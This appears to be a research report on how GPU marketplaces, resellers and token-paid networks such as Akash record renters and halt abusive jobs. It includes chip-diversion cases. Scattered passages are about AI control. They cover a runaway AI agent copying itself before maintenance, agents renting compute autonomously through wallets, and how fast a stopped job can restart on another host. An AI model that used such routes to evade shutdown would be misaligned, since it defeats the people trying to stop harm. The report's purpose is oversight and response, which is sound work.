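Vast.ai's everyday guidance for hosts has no procedure for handling a renter's job that is attacking someone, though the full terms are in the hosting agreement. The closest is a command for unplanned maintenance, *schedule maint*. The host enters a machine, a start time, a duration and, optionally, a category (power, internet, disk, GPU, software or other). Vast.ai then notifies the renters that the machine is going down and that they should save their work. Announcing the maintenance first reduces the loss of reliability, but it also warns whoever is behind the attack.

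Vast.ai has more freedom than the host to identify the renter. Its privacy policy lets it disclose personal details when it believes this is appropriate to investigate or prevent illegal activity. It may also answer a police request for cooperation without waiting for a court order. But the policy doesn't oblige Vast.ai to give the renter's name to a host or a victim, and it sets no time limit.

TensorDock, another marketplace, deals with crime more directly. Its *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024) lets a host ask to end the agreement "if and only if there is documented evidence of illegal activities". TensorDock then gets 14 days of free access to the machines to move customers' data elsewhere. This procedure lets a host leave the marketplace, but it is poorly suited to stopping a single job quickly, and it doesn't clearly let the host shut down the offending job during those 14 days.

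Hosts may also find it hard to get the documented evidence, because the same agreement forbids them to access customers' data, or any service a customer is using, without TensorDock's prior written consent. A host that follows this rule has to rely on a victim's complaint and on what it can measure from outside the machine, such as network traffic. If it looks inside the machine to confirm the complaint, it may find the evidence but break the agreement by doing so.

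TensorDock accepts that a host's security systems may disconnect a customer when they detect malicious traffic, and it doesn't count these interruptions as downtime or charge the host for them. A host can therefore use a firewall to cut off an attacker's traffic without a penalty. The clause that allows this appears in a paragraph on disconnections of less than an hour, so it may not cover longer blocks, although its wording is general.

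TensorDock can act much more freely than its hosts. Its *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (2024) allows the company to suspend accounts, remove data, block or intercept traffic and report customers to the police, even if a customer broke the rules by accident. The company accepts abuse reports by email but expressly takes on no duty to investigate or act. Hosts have a duty to keep their machines running, so they depend on TensorDock to stop an abusive job.

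### How RunPod, TensorDock and Salad compare

TensorDock renters contract with the company itself. TensorDock's *Terms of Service (TOS)* (2024) require accurate account details, which the company may verify before it accepts an order. Renters also declare that they are buying for themselves and not for resale or for use by another entity. This declaration identifies the end customer only if the renter is truthful. Because a dishonest reseller can make it too, it mainly gives TensorDock a reason to close the account later.

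RunPod also contracts directly with the renter. RunPod's *Data Processing Agreement* describes data passing from the customer to RunPod and, in some cases, on to a subprocessor. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms, RunPod forbids hosts to inspect customers' data and can close the accounts of customers who misuse the service.

RunPod is somewhat more lenient than Vast.ai about planned interruptions. Under the rules in RunPod's *Maintenance and reliability* as of May 2025, a host may take down a machine with active users during a maintenance window without affecting its score. RunPod stops offering the machine to new customers four days before the window. Any other event that may affect customers' work lowers the score, and too much maintenance brings further penalties. RunPod also has an option for immediate maintenance and asks hosts to contact it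 on Discord or Slack before doing anything that could affect users' data.

Salad relies mainly on home gaming PCs, whose owners run its app when they aren't using the machine. The customer asks Salad for a number of copies of a container, and Salad chooses the PCs. When an owner closes the app to play a game, Salad starts another copy on a different PC. Owners can leave at any time, so they have little reason to hesitate before stopping a suspicious job. But the job then continues on another owner's PC, and only Salad or the customer can end it permanently.

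An ordinary rental on Vast.ai, RunPod or TensorDock normally stays on one machine. Vast.ai and RunPod also sell "serverless" computing, in which the platform sends each request to any available worker, so if a host stops one worker, the requests can go to another. Ending such a job on Vast.ai requires deleting the endpoint (the address that receives the requests), which also deletes the groups of workers behind it. TensorDock's *Downtime Compensation* (2024) advises renters to spread a model that answers users over several hosts, which means that no single host can stop the service.

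| Platform | Who contracts with the renter | What the host may inspect | Who can delete a job | Does it restart elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Vast.ai for the platform; the rental contract also binds the host | Must protect renters' data, but can technically read containers | Renter or Vast.ai; the host can kill it locally | Not normally; serverless requests can move |
| RunPod | RunPod | Customers' data is off limits | Renter or RunPod; the host can take down the machine | Not normally; serverless requests can move |
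| TensorDock | TensorDock | Nothing in use by a customer without written consent | Renter or TensorDock; the host can cut it off locally | Only if the renter arranges it |
| Salad | Salad | Salad tries to keep owners out of containers | Customer or Salad; the owner can only end the local copy | Yes, automatically |

### Eight GPUs, three renters and one job to stop

Suppose a host lists a server with eight H100s on Vast.ai for $2 per GPU per hour and allows renters to take as few as two GPUs. A university group rents four to train a model, and a film studio rents two for visual effects. A third renter takes the last two, which together have 160 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed open model of somewhat under 300 billion parameters. Before Vast.ai's fee, the host earns $16 an hour, including $4 from the third renter.

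The hospital complains that the server is attacking its network. If all three containers share the server's public internet address, the host can't tell from the complaint which renter is responsible. While the attack continues, the host can list each container's open connections and look for the hospital's address, which it finds in the third renter's container. If the attack had already ended, the host would need saved connection logs, which a hobbyist may not keep.

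The host now has several options:

- **Stop the container.** The university and the studio notice nothing. But the rental contract still exists, and the third renter may be able to start the container again through Vast.ai's control plane. If the host prevents this, the machine's reliability score may fall.
- **Schedule maintenance.** This applies to the whole server. All three renters get a warning, and a runaway AI agent could use the time to copy itself to another machine.
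- **Cut the power.** The attack from this server stops at once, but so do the other two jobs. The university loses everything since it last saved its progress.
- **Ask Vast.ai to destroy the job.** Vast.ai can do this without affecting the others, and it can check whether the same account has rented machines from other hosts. But destroying a job on Vast.ai permanently deletes its data, which may include the best evidence of what happened.

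As in other cases of incomplete evidence, the host should probably start by blocking network traffic, in this case only for the third container. This preserves the evidence by leaving the container in place. The host can then send Vast.ai the machine ID, the container ID and the time of the attack, which Vast.ai can use to find the account and any other jobs it has running. The renter may still be able to delete the container and the evidence with it, so the host should make a copy if the law and its agreement allow it.

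Under TensorDock's terms, a host that turned off the same server for a day would face a standard penalty of five times the hourly rate, or $1,920 (5 × $16 × 24). The penalty would double to $3,840 for one of TensorDock's top hosts, according to its compensation page. Both figures assume that each renter spent enough in the previous month for the compensation to stay under TensorDock's cap. Blocking only the malicious traffic should incur no penalty, because of the exception for security systems.

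The penalty for stopping only the third renter's virtual machine is harder to predict. TensorDock measures downtime by checking from at least four places whether the whole server is offline. This server would still be online, so the automatic penalty might not apply, but TensorDock could argue that the host had interfered with a customer's service without written consent. A careful host would ask TensorDock for that consent first, and the job would keep running until TensorDock answered.

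## Resellers, capacity brokers and smaller cloud companies

A neocloud with a thousand GPUs may have only one customer, which signed for three years and rents the machines on to others. The neocloud has probably negotiated with this customer for months and checked that it can pay, so it knows the customer far better than a hobbyist host on Vast.ai knows renters who may change every afternoon. But its records of the customer don't show who decides what runs on the GPUs when the customer rents them out.

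### Three contracts for one server

Suppose a neocloud leases 128 bare-metal servers, with eight GPUs each, to a larger cloud company for three years. The cloud company leases 16 servers that it doesn't need for now to a broker for six months. The broker rents one of those to a translation company for three weeks. This broker is a reseller because it signs its own contracts, whereas some brokers only introduce buyers to sellers.

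Each contract has an ordinary business reason. The neocloud borrowed money to buy its GPUs, and according to A&O Shearman, lenders want reliable long-term customer contracts before they finance such purchases. The larger cloud gets machines sooner than it could install its own. The broker bets that it can rent out the servers for short periods at a higher price.

Now suppose an investigator traces an attack to one of the broker's servers.

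| Party | Customer in its records | What it could tell the investigator | What it could halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocloud | The larger cloud | Which physical server used the address, and that it belongs to the 128-server lease | Any one server, or all 128 |
| Larger cloud | The broker | That the server was one of 16 leased to the broker, and the dates | The broker's access to one or all of its 16 servers |
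| Broker | The translation company | The company's name, payment details and rental dates | That one rental |
| Translation company | None; it is the end customer | Which program was running and which employee or agent started it | The job itself |

An investigator who asks only the neocloud will get the name of a respectable cloud company, which is true but of little use. Each further name takes another request, perhaps to a company in another country that is bound by contract to keep its customers confidential. Getting the date right also matters more with each step. The neocloud's record stays the same for three years, so a date that is wrong by a few days would not change its answer. The broker's record stays the same for only three weeks, so the same error could lead the broker to name the wrong customer.

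The chain is often shorter when the first company to lease the servers develops AI models, because that company is usually the end customer. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nscale, a British neocloud, has won deals worth billions of dollars with Microsoft, a cloud provider, and Anthropic, an AI developer. Nscale could reasonably expect Anthropic to know what runs on the servers it leases, but Microsoft might be using its servers itself or renting them to any of its own cloud customers.

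### Cutting off one server or the whole lease

Because the lease is for bare metal, the neocloud in the example can turn off any of the 128 servers within minutes but has no list of the jobs on them.

The broker probably runs Kubernetes or Slurm across its 16 servers and treats them as one pool. If the neocloud turns off the server named in the complaint, the broker's scheduler may treat this as a hardware fault and restart the job on one of the other 15. The neocloud could shut down the whole pool, but it may not know which servers are in it, because its records show only a lease of 128 servers to the larger cloud. Unless the larger cloud provides the list, the neocloud has to choose between turning off one server, which may not stop the job, and turning off all 128, which would cut off everyone using their 1,024 GPUs.

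A neocloud would hesitate to shut down all of a larger cloud's servers over one of that cloud's customers. A&O Shearman describes how lenders examine the termination clauses in a neocloud's most important contracts, since losing a major customer could endanger the loan. The larger cloud may also have done nothing wrong, and it could claim damages for the shutdown. The neocloud would probably cut the single server's network connection and call the larger cloud.

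Turning off a server affects fewer other users when the job running on it is large. A copy of Kimi K3, for example, needs almost a whole B200 server, so shutting that server down would hardly affect anyone else, though the copy could restart elsewhere.

### White-label resale

In white-label resale, a company sells someone else's product under its own brand. The buyer of a white-label GPU cloud signs up on the reseller's website, pays the reseller and contacts the reseller's staff when something breaks. hosted·ai's *White-label GPU cloud* (2026), a sales article from a company that makes software for such resellers, describes a portal with the reseller's logo, web address and prices. The reseller can use its own hardware or get GPUs through a wholesale network called GPU Mesh. The buyer sees hosted·ai's name only if the reseller mentions it, and the reseller doesn't have to name the wholesale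 supplier either.

A white-label reseller that runs its own portal creates the accounts, sets limits for each user, and measures how much GPU time and memory each customer uses. This helps investigators, because the reseller can connect a name to a job much better than one that just passes on a server and its password. But if a buyer such as the translation company loses control of its account and can't reach the reseller, it has nobody else to call.

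A reseller that simply passes on GPUs from a large cloud earns very little on each one. In hosted·ai's example, the reseller buys an hour on an H100 for $6.88 and sells it for $7.50. A customer who rents one GPU for four hours brings in $2.48 after the cost of the GPU, which doesn't pay for much identity checking. hosted·ai sells an alternative to ordinary resale, so it has an interest in making resale look unattractive, but thin margins are a plausible problem.

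The alternative is overcommitment, selling more GPU slots than there are GPUs on the assumption that customers won't all be busy at the same time. hosted·ai's software lets the reseller sell between two and ten slots per GPU. In the article's example, a GPU costs $1.50 an hour and five slots sell for $2.50 each, so the revenue is $12.50. It is optimistic to assume that every slot sells at full price, but even half that revenue would give a reseller a strong reason to put many customers on each GPU.

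An eight-GPU server with five slots per GPU has room for 40 customers, and only the reseller can stop one of them without interrupting the other 39. According to hosted·ai, a new brand typically gets its first paying customer two to four weeks after installation, so the supplier may be relying on a company with almost no record of handling complaints.

### SF Compute and the trade in GPU hours

San Francisco Compute (SF Compute) runs an exchange where customers buy and sell contracts for GPU time. Under its *Terms of Service* (2025), each listed contract specifies a price, start time, duration, number of nodes (servers), data centre region and machine type, but not the supplier's name. A buyer's order stays open until someone sells at the offered price or the buyer cancels it. The terms also prohibit spoofing, a trick from financial markets in which traders try to move the price by placing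 orders they don't intend to fill.

Suppose a laboratory buys four eight-GPU nodes for 30 days and finishes its work after 20. If SF Compute has authorised it to resell, it can offer the last ten days, or 7,680 GPU-hours (4 × 8 × 240), on the exchange. When a buyer takes over, the company that runs the nodes may notice only that one set of software has replaced another. SF Compute has an account for both the seller and the buyer, so it can work out who held the contract at the time of an attack.

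SF Compute's terms forbid customers to privately resell or rent out the service, or to give any third party access to it. When a company opens an account, every employee who uses it must also complete an application. If customers obey these rules, SF Compute has a record of everyone with access to the GPUs, which most companies in a nested lease lack. But the terms don't specify what the sign-up process checks, and they disclaim any warranty about customers' identity, character or conduct.

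SF Compute forbids unlawful and fraudulent use. It and its service providers may monitor customers' use and data to investigate a possible breach or a security problem. They may suspend access immediately if they reasonably believe that a customer has broken the terms, or if they suspect in good faith that somebody is using a stolen login. SF Compute normally gives ten days' notice before ending a customer's use of the exchange, but it can do so without notice if a government authority asks.

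SF Compute may also suspend a customer when it reasonably believes this is necessary to prevent one of its own suppliers from suspending or ending service to SF Compute. If a neocloud that provides the nodes threatens to withdraw them, SF Compute therefore has a clear contractual right to suspend the customer responsible, even if the neocloud doesn't know who that customer is.

### One account for many clouds

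An aggregator lets a customer run jobs on several clouds through one account and with one bill. For example, if the customer asks for eight H100s in Europe at under $3 an hour each, the aggregator's software compares the offers and starts the job on the cheapest suitable machine.

What the cloud company knows about the customer depends on whose account the software uses. If the aggregator has its own account with each cloud company, the company treats the aggregator as its customer, and only the aggregator can match the machine to a name. If the customer has connected its own cloud accounts, the software uses the customer's access keys. The cloud company then has the same identity record as for any direct customer, and the aggregator is closer to a tool than a reseller.

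This kind of software can also restart a job on a second cloud when the first runs out of machines. It may treat a deliberate shutdown the same way, so an attack that the first cloud stops could resume from another company's network. The first cloud can't see this happen, but the aggregator can, and it may be the only company able to find and delete all of a customer's jobs on several clouds at once.

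If the aggregator names the host, as Shadeform does, an honest customer who has lost control of a job can also contact the host directly.

### Nvidia's blind matching service

Nvidia runs a service called Compute MatchMake, which matches organisations that need GPUs with neoclouds that have them. Under Nvidia's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*, a customer can see the hardware, region and capacity on offer but not the provider's name. The customer sends a reservation request, and the provider finds out who sent it only after formally accepting it. Each side promises not to investigate the other's identity before then. The stated purpose is for both sides to choose on technical grounds rather than on reputation or existing relationships.

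The provider can still check an anonymous customer, because accepting a request does not create a contract and the provider learns the customer's name before it signs. But it may have to hurry, since a customer can send the same request to several providers and the first to sign a final agreement gets the business. A provider that spends a week finding out who owns the customer could lose to one that signs on the second day.

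Nvidia collects each user's name, organisation and business email address. Once two users sign a contract, they must tell Nvidia how much capacity it covers, when it starts and how long it lasts. Nvidia expects not to know who has matched with whom except through these reports. It is not a party to the contract and takes no responsibility for what customers do with the GPUs. It can suspend an account without notice for unlawful use or misuse of the service, but that only prevents further matches, since Nvidia doesn't run the machines.

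These terms, which apply on top of Nvidia's general ones, contain no rule about resale and don't require customers to name the final user. A broker with a business email address qualifies as a customer. When the two sides reveal their identities, the provider would receive the broker's name and would have to ask separately who would use the GPUs.

### ByteDance behind a subsidiary in Norway

In several large GPU deals, the company behind the customer became known through journalists' reporting rather than public filings. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) reviews the documents from one of these deals. In September 2026, Nscale filed a prospectus for a planned share sale in New York. The company warned that a few customers provided much of its revenue but did not name the largest. Five days later, the Financial Times reported that the largest customer in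 2025 had been a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

A supporting document, a $105 million loan agreement first signed in June 2025, mentions a cloud contract between the subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., and an Nscale company. The loan financed 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at Nscale's data centre in Glomfjord, Norway. Neither the prospectus nor the loan agreement mentions ByteDance. Spring accounted for about $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue that year.

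According to the Financial Times, the arrangement was legal. Nothing in these reports suggests that Spring deceived Nscale, which may have known all along who owned its customer. Someone reading only the filings could not have told who that was. If a job on those servers had started attacking somebody, Nscale could have called Spring, so knowing the subsidiary's name would probably have been enough to stop it. An investigator trying to find out who ultimately controlled the work would have needed to look into Spring's ownership.

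Nscale has since made larger agreements of this kind. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* summarises a December 2026 Financial Times report based on internal documents and people familiar with the deals. Tencent, another Chinese technology company, is to lease about 6,000 GB300 chips at a data centre in Indonesia from early 2027. A US rule of November 2026 now requires licences for some arrangements like this.

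### Tencent and the "large customer" in Japan

The Japanese case has an extra company in the middle. Datasection, a marketing-technology firm that became a neocloud, agreed in July 2025 to a $406 million contract with a customer it described only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. It bought 5,000 B200 chips for $272 million, and the equipment reached Japan in August. An $800 million deal for a second site in Sydney soon followed.

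In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Datasection's customer was Tencent. According to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, a Russian summary of that report, a Tokyo company called NowNaw acted as intermediary, reportedly to protect data. Most of Datasection's first 15,000 or so Blackwell chips (Nvidia's generation that includes the B200 and B300) were reportedly reserved for Tencent. Datasection refused to comment on Tencent and spoke only of a "large customer".

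The account of Tencent's role therefore rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources. The companies involved said that they were complying with the law, and Datasection said that Nvidia and the US Commerce Department had approved its use of the chips. Datasection also kept the right to end the contracts if US rules on China changed. It expected to find new customers easily, with the machines idle for about a week at worst. The right to end the whole lease does not show whether Datasection or NowNaw could identify and stop a single job.

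### The dispute over Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company with its main data centres in Malaysia. It had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath Online, a Thai news site citing Bloomberg, but later imported Nvidia equipment worth far more. Nvidia had appointed it an official cloud partner. Since then, journalists, governments and the companies involved have disagreed about who owns Megaspeed, who uses its GPUs and whether some ended up in China.

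In October 2025, the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises the investigation's allegations that Megaspeed made the chips available to Chinese companies and that it re-exported them to China. Chinese companies could generally rent GPUs abroad legally at the time, but sending such chips to China required a US licence.

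Megaspeed had bought the hardware through Aivres, a US server maker and a subsidiary of the sanctioned Chinese company Inspur, rather than directly from Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Nvidia therefore had to learn what Megaspeed owned from its suppliers' records or by visiting. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a copy of the New York Times article, quotes an Nvidia spokesman as saying that staff had visited several times and found no evidence of diversion. He described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud with no Chinese shareholders.

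By then, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. US Commerce Department investigators had been looking into the company since 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, according to a November 2026 US government statement reported in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. The listing could have been a precaution, so it doesn't contradict the spokesman, but his public comments were more reassuring than Nvidia's decision to stop sales.

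Bloomberg later reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw during its checks, according to a one-line summary from Ben's Bites, *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The gap shows that visits to a data centre can miss a large part of an operator's hardware. It doesn't by itself prove smuggling, because the other chips may have been in storage or at a site Nvidia had not visited.

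In their short review *MegaSpeed*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel name Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, as the main customer for Megaspeed's GPUs, but they give no evidence for this. They also could not get access to any Megaspeed service to test it.

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so they need a licence for any item under US export rules and will probably be refused. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department based the decision on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim to have proved any. One of the other six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, which news reports identify as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. As of late November, no criminal charges against Megaspeed had been reported, and the company says it follows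 US export rules.

Investigators in Malaysia are examining whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary sent any hardware abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that after months of work they had not established that it did, and that the prime minister said there was no evidence that any hardware had left the country. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to count its GPUs.

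A related discovery in Shanghai shows how one company in a chain can withhold a buyer's name. Bloomberg found documents describing a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a data centre linked to Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Bloomberg traced the serial number to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, which presumably knew who had first bought the rack but declined to say, citing company policy. UA.News' *Nvidia Blackwell systems installed at Shanghai data center* reports that Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted the equipment.

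### Deals in which the supplier knew the end customer

A long chain of intermediaries doesn't necessarily hide the end user. ByteDance is also due to use 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through a local operator, Aolani Cloud, with hardware from Aivres. Nvidia knew that ByteDance would be the user and said publicly that it had no objection, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

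A supplier can know the end customer before the operator does. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought 32 racks with 2,304 Blackwell chips from Aivres for about $100 million. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* relays a Wall Street Journal report whose sources say Aivres found Indosat a customer for the racks, the Chinese start-up INF Tech, before selling them.

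These deals were all very large and the customer's nationality attracted attention, so journalists and governments spent months identifying the customer. Nobody is likely to do the same for a broker's customer who rents eight GPUs for three weeks. The reports also contain no example of an operator that tried and failed to stop a particular job. They are good evidence that a GPU company's records can leave out the ultimate customer, but they provide little evidence of how quickly anyone could halt that customer's work.

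### The case for having intermediaries

A&O Shearman explains that direct access to GPUs is expensive and difficult for companies whose needs are small or irregular. A GPU cloud can combine the demand of many such customers, place large and predictable orders with the manufacturer and get priority when chips are scarce. Without GPU clouds, more of the supply would probably go to the few firms that can order tens of thousands of chips at a time.

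Prices can also be much lower. Amazon charges $6.88 an hour for an H100 without a long commitment, according to hosted·ai. Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* cites SemiAnalysis's figure of roughly $2.80 an hour in August 2026 on a one-year contract. A broker can sign a one-year contract that wouldn't make sense for a translation company that needs eight H100s for three weeks.

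Those three weeks come to 4,032 GPU-hours (8 × 504), which would cost about $27,700 at Amazon's price. If the broker charges $4 per GPU-hour, a rate invented for this example, the translation company pays about $16,100. The broker pays about $11,300 for those hours and keeps $4,800 to cover its expenses and the weeks when nobody rents the server. An intermediary can therefore profit and still save its customer a lot of money. An exchange can do the same with capacity that has already been sold. The laboratory on SF Compute would otherwise have paid for ten days of idle machines while another customer went without.

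Resellers may also know their customers better than the operator can. A broker with 40 customers in one country can speak their language, visit their offices and recognise that a translation company has no reason to scan hospital networks. The neocloud operating the hardware has never heard of the translation company and sees only a busy server. A good reseller can therefore make a suspicious job easier to recognise, but only if it watches its machines and answers complaints at night, and a reseller that earns 62 cents an hour may not do either.

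Even a conscientious reseller has a reason to keep its customers' names from its supplier. hosted·ai warns resellers that customers who can see they are really using Amazon may eventually go there directly. A neocloud with a broker's customer list could also offer each customer a lower price. A broker may therefore refuse to hand over its list in advance, even if it is willing to give a name to the police or to delete a job itself when the neocloud complains.

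## Compute networks paid in tokens

Akash is a marketplace for computing power. Unlike a broker, which can keep its customer list private, it records its orders, bids and leases on a blockchain that anyone can read. The records show which wallet rented from which host, when and at what price, but they contain no names.

Overclock Labs, a company in San Francisco, created Akash and still leads its development. Akash relies on validators, operators whose computers check new transactions and add them to the blockchain in blocks about six seconds apart. Holders of the network's token, AKT, can vote on changes to the network's rules. Renters pay in a second token, ACT, worth about a dollar. Under a system that started in 2026, the network buys and destroys AKT to issue ACT, which goes to the hosts, according to Blockworks' *Akash Network Token Transparency Filing*.

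### One deployment, from request to closure

Suppose a developer wants to run a chatbot on one GPU. She writes a file that names the container image (the packaged program to download and start), the hardware she needs and the most she will pay. Her software then publishes an order that lists the hardware and price limit but not the image. The order stays open for about five minutes, according to Akash's *Deployments & Lifecycle*.

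Each host's software compares the order with the host's available hardware and automatically submits a bid. Most bids arrive within 30 to 120 seconds, according to Akash's *Providers & Leases*. The host must put down a deposit for each bid and gets it back when the bid closes. Akash's *How does the Marketplace work?* describes the deposit as partly a security measure. Without it, a host could cheaply flood the network with bids.

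The developer accepts a bid, and the blockchain records a lease about six seconds later. She then sends the full job description, which Akash calls the manifest, directly to the host over an encrypted connection. The manifest includes the image, the network ports, the program's settings and any password for a private image. According to Akash's *Manifest Service*, the host's software waits for the manifest and checks that it matches the lease. It then starts the container.

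The developer has paid in advance into an escrow account, which pays the host for each block. At 0.01 ACT per block and 600 blocks an hour, the job costs 6 ACT an hour, so a deposit of 60 ACT lasts ten hours. When the account is empty, the container stops, and she needs a new deployment to run it again.

Other people can also add money to the account. *Akash*, Javed's review of the network's year in 2025, mentions grant programmes that could pay for a developer's GPU without controlling the job. An investigator who traces the deposit may therefore find a sponsor who was not involved in the attack.

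The developer ends the job by closing the deployment, which also returns whatever remains in escrow. If she closes only the lease, the network automatically publishes a new order for the same job. This helps a customer who wants a better host, but it could surprise someone trying to shut down a hijacked job. The job restarts only after somebody accepts a new bid and sends the manifest, but a hijacker with the developer's wallet key could do both.

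### What the blockchain shows and what only the host sees

Suppose the developer's container attacks the hospital from the earlier examples. Once the host has found the container responsible, labels on its system give the renter's wallet address and the lease's identifying numbers, according to Akash's *Lease Management*. Anyone with those details can find that lease on the blockchain. Akash avoids most of the work needed in a chain of resellers, where each company would have to match its own order number with its neighbour's.

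An investigator can also search the public record for every lease under the renter's wallet address and see which host runs each one, without any company's permission. On Vast.ai, only the company could provide such a list. The search would miss jobs under a second wallet, though, and new wallets are free to create.

Hosts are easier to find as well. They publish details on the blockchain that may include their city and data centre, and a job normally gets a web address under the host's own domain. A host that wants an official audit must also provide a Discord username, according to Akash's *Operations*. These details give a victim somebody to contact, but they don't prove who owns the machine. Anyone on the network can vouch for a host's details, so a renter has to decide which auditors to trust.

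The blockchain doesn't show which program a job runs, so an outsider can't search it for every job that runs a certain model. Akash's *Providers & Leases* states that the manifest stays off the blockchain, which fits how the host's software waits for the renter to send it. Akash's *Architectural Overview* calls the manifest a public document on the blockchain, but the contents it lists, such as hardware minimums and a maximum price, are those of the order.

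On Akash, as on other platforms, the host can read an ordinary container's memory. Osuri, the founder of Akash and head of Overclock Labs, writes in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that renters' privacy used to depend on hosts' reputation, on audits and on the assumption that hosts had little time or reason to look.

Akash now has an experimental mode that encrypts a job's memory. In this mode, the container image must come from a public registry, so a host that receives a complaint can download and examine a copy. This may not help much if the job runs an AI model, because Akash's *Confidential Compute* recommends small images that download the model after they start.

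### Where a real name may exist

Many renters on Akash use Akash Console, a website where they sign in with an email address or a Google or GitHub account and pay by card. The Console manages a wallet for each renter and signs their transactions for them. The blockchain shows only the wallet address, but the Console's operator can connect that address to a login and a payment. Murty's *Billing & Usage Analytics in Akash Console & API* describes a page where card customers see their purchases, receipts and usage, so the operator has this history too.

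Card users account for over 85% of spending through the Console, according to Akash's *Console Split*. This helps investigators, but the figure excludes renters who reach the network by other routes, such as the command line.

The Console used to accept customers with their own wallets. Beauchamp announced in *Introducing Console Air* that from 18 May 2026 these customers would need a separate program, Console Air, which anyone can download to run their own copy. It has no email sign-up and takes no cards, so Overclock Labs has no customer account to look up or suspend.

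*Console Split* defends this option as a core property of the network. A renter with a wallet doesn't need a company's approval and can't lose access because that company closes the account. This matters to people with unpopular but legal projects, and to people whose bank cards don't work on foreign websites.

It also suits AI agents. Javed writes that Akash, in its plans for 2025, expected agents to eventually rent most of the computing power, rather than human engineers. One partner, Morpheus, supports agents that hold cryptocurrency and pay for computing on their own. An agent with a funded wallet could complete every step of the developer's rental without an email address, a card or a human, and the host would have no reason to notice that the renter was an agent.

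### How a host ends a job

A host ends a job by closing its bid, which also ends the lease. To do this, it sends a transaction with the renter's wallet address and the numbers that identify the lease. According to Akash's *Provider Lease Management*, the renter pays nothing after that. The deployment pauses, and the remaining deposit stays in escrow until the renter closes the deployment, which the host cannot do.

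After a communication fault, a lease on Akash can end on the blockchain while the container keeps running. Akash calls this a "dangling deployment" and considers it rare. It instructs hosts to check that the job has stopped, which is especially important if the job was attacking someone.

Akash defines four reasons that a host can give for closing a bid:

- The job or its environment is unstable.
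- The host plans to retire the hardware.
- The renter didn't send a manifest in time.
- The host gives no specific reason.

Renters on Akash can now see why a lease ended, under a change described in Akash's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024) and completed in June 2026. Akash made this change because renters often blamed the host when their own money had run out. Its software reserves the codes from 10000 to 19999 for hosts' reasons but so far defines only four, none of which covers abuse. A host that stops an attack would therefore probably have to end the lease without giving a specific reason. The record can show that the host ended the lease, but another host that looks up the renter's wallet can't tell an attacker from a customer with a faulty program. Akash could fix this fairly easily by assigning one of the unused codes to abuse.

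Hosts can also block particular container images, but only after winning the job, because the image arrives with the manifest. An early script for hosts checked the running jobs every five minutes and closed the bid for any job whose image was on a blocklist. The example entries were programs that earn money by letting strangers use the host's internet connection.

Such a list works against people who don't bother to hide what they run. An attacker can copy the image under another name, or start with a plain Linux image and download everything else later.

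### The notice period introduced in 2026

When a host closes a bid without warning, the renter may lose data. Akash's *Resource Reclamation*, a change completed in June 2026, lets a host and renter agree on a notice period of one hour to 30 days. A renter can set a minimum in the order, and the network then rejects bids that offer less. A host can also offer a notice period when the renter hasn't asked for one. Without a notice period, the host can still close its bid immediately.

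If the lease has a notice period, the host must first announce that it wants the hardware back. The blockchain then sets a deadline and rejects any attempt by the host to close the bid before then, even if the renter is using the hardware illegally. The renter keeps paying the full price during this period. The lease can end early only if the renter closes it, which the renter can do at any time, or if the escrow account runs out of money.

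Suppose the attacker's lease has a 24-hour notice period, and the host reads the hospital's complaint at 3 p.m. on Tuesday. The host can't end the lease until 3 p.m. on Wednesday, but it can stop the attack before then by blocking the container's traffic or turning off the machine, because the blockchain doesn't control the hardware. At 6 ACT an hour, the escrow account would then pay the host up to 144 ACT for a job that no longer runs, and the renter might object.

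A host that depends on automatic tools could have more trouble. If its image-blocking script works by closing bids, the script will fail on every lease with a notice period until the deadline passes. An attacker who knows this can request a 30-day notice period at no charge, although some hosts won't bid on such an order and the attacker has to keep enough money in escrow.

### Taking the same job to another host

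After a host closes its bid, the network doesn't automatically offer the job to other hosts, so the renter has to reopen the bidding or create a new deployment. Akash's *Deploy with akt* describes a single command that publishes the order, selects a bid, creates the lease and sends the manifest. Either a person or a program can run it.

By Akash's own timings, bidding takes 30 to 120 seconds and the lease takes another 6. The new host then has to download the program and the model. A 140-gigabyte model takes at least 112 seconds to download over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. In good conditions, the attacker could have the model on a new host about two and a half to four minutes after the first host stopped it.

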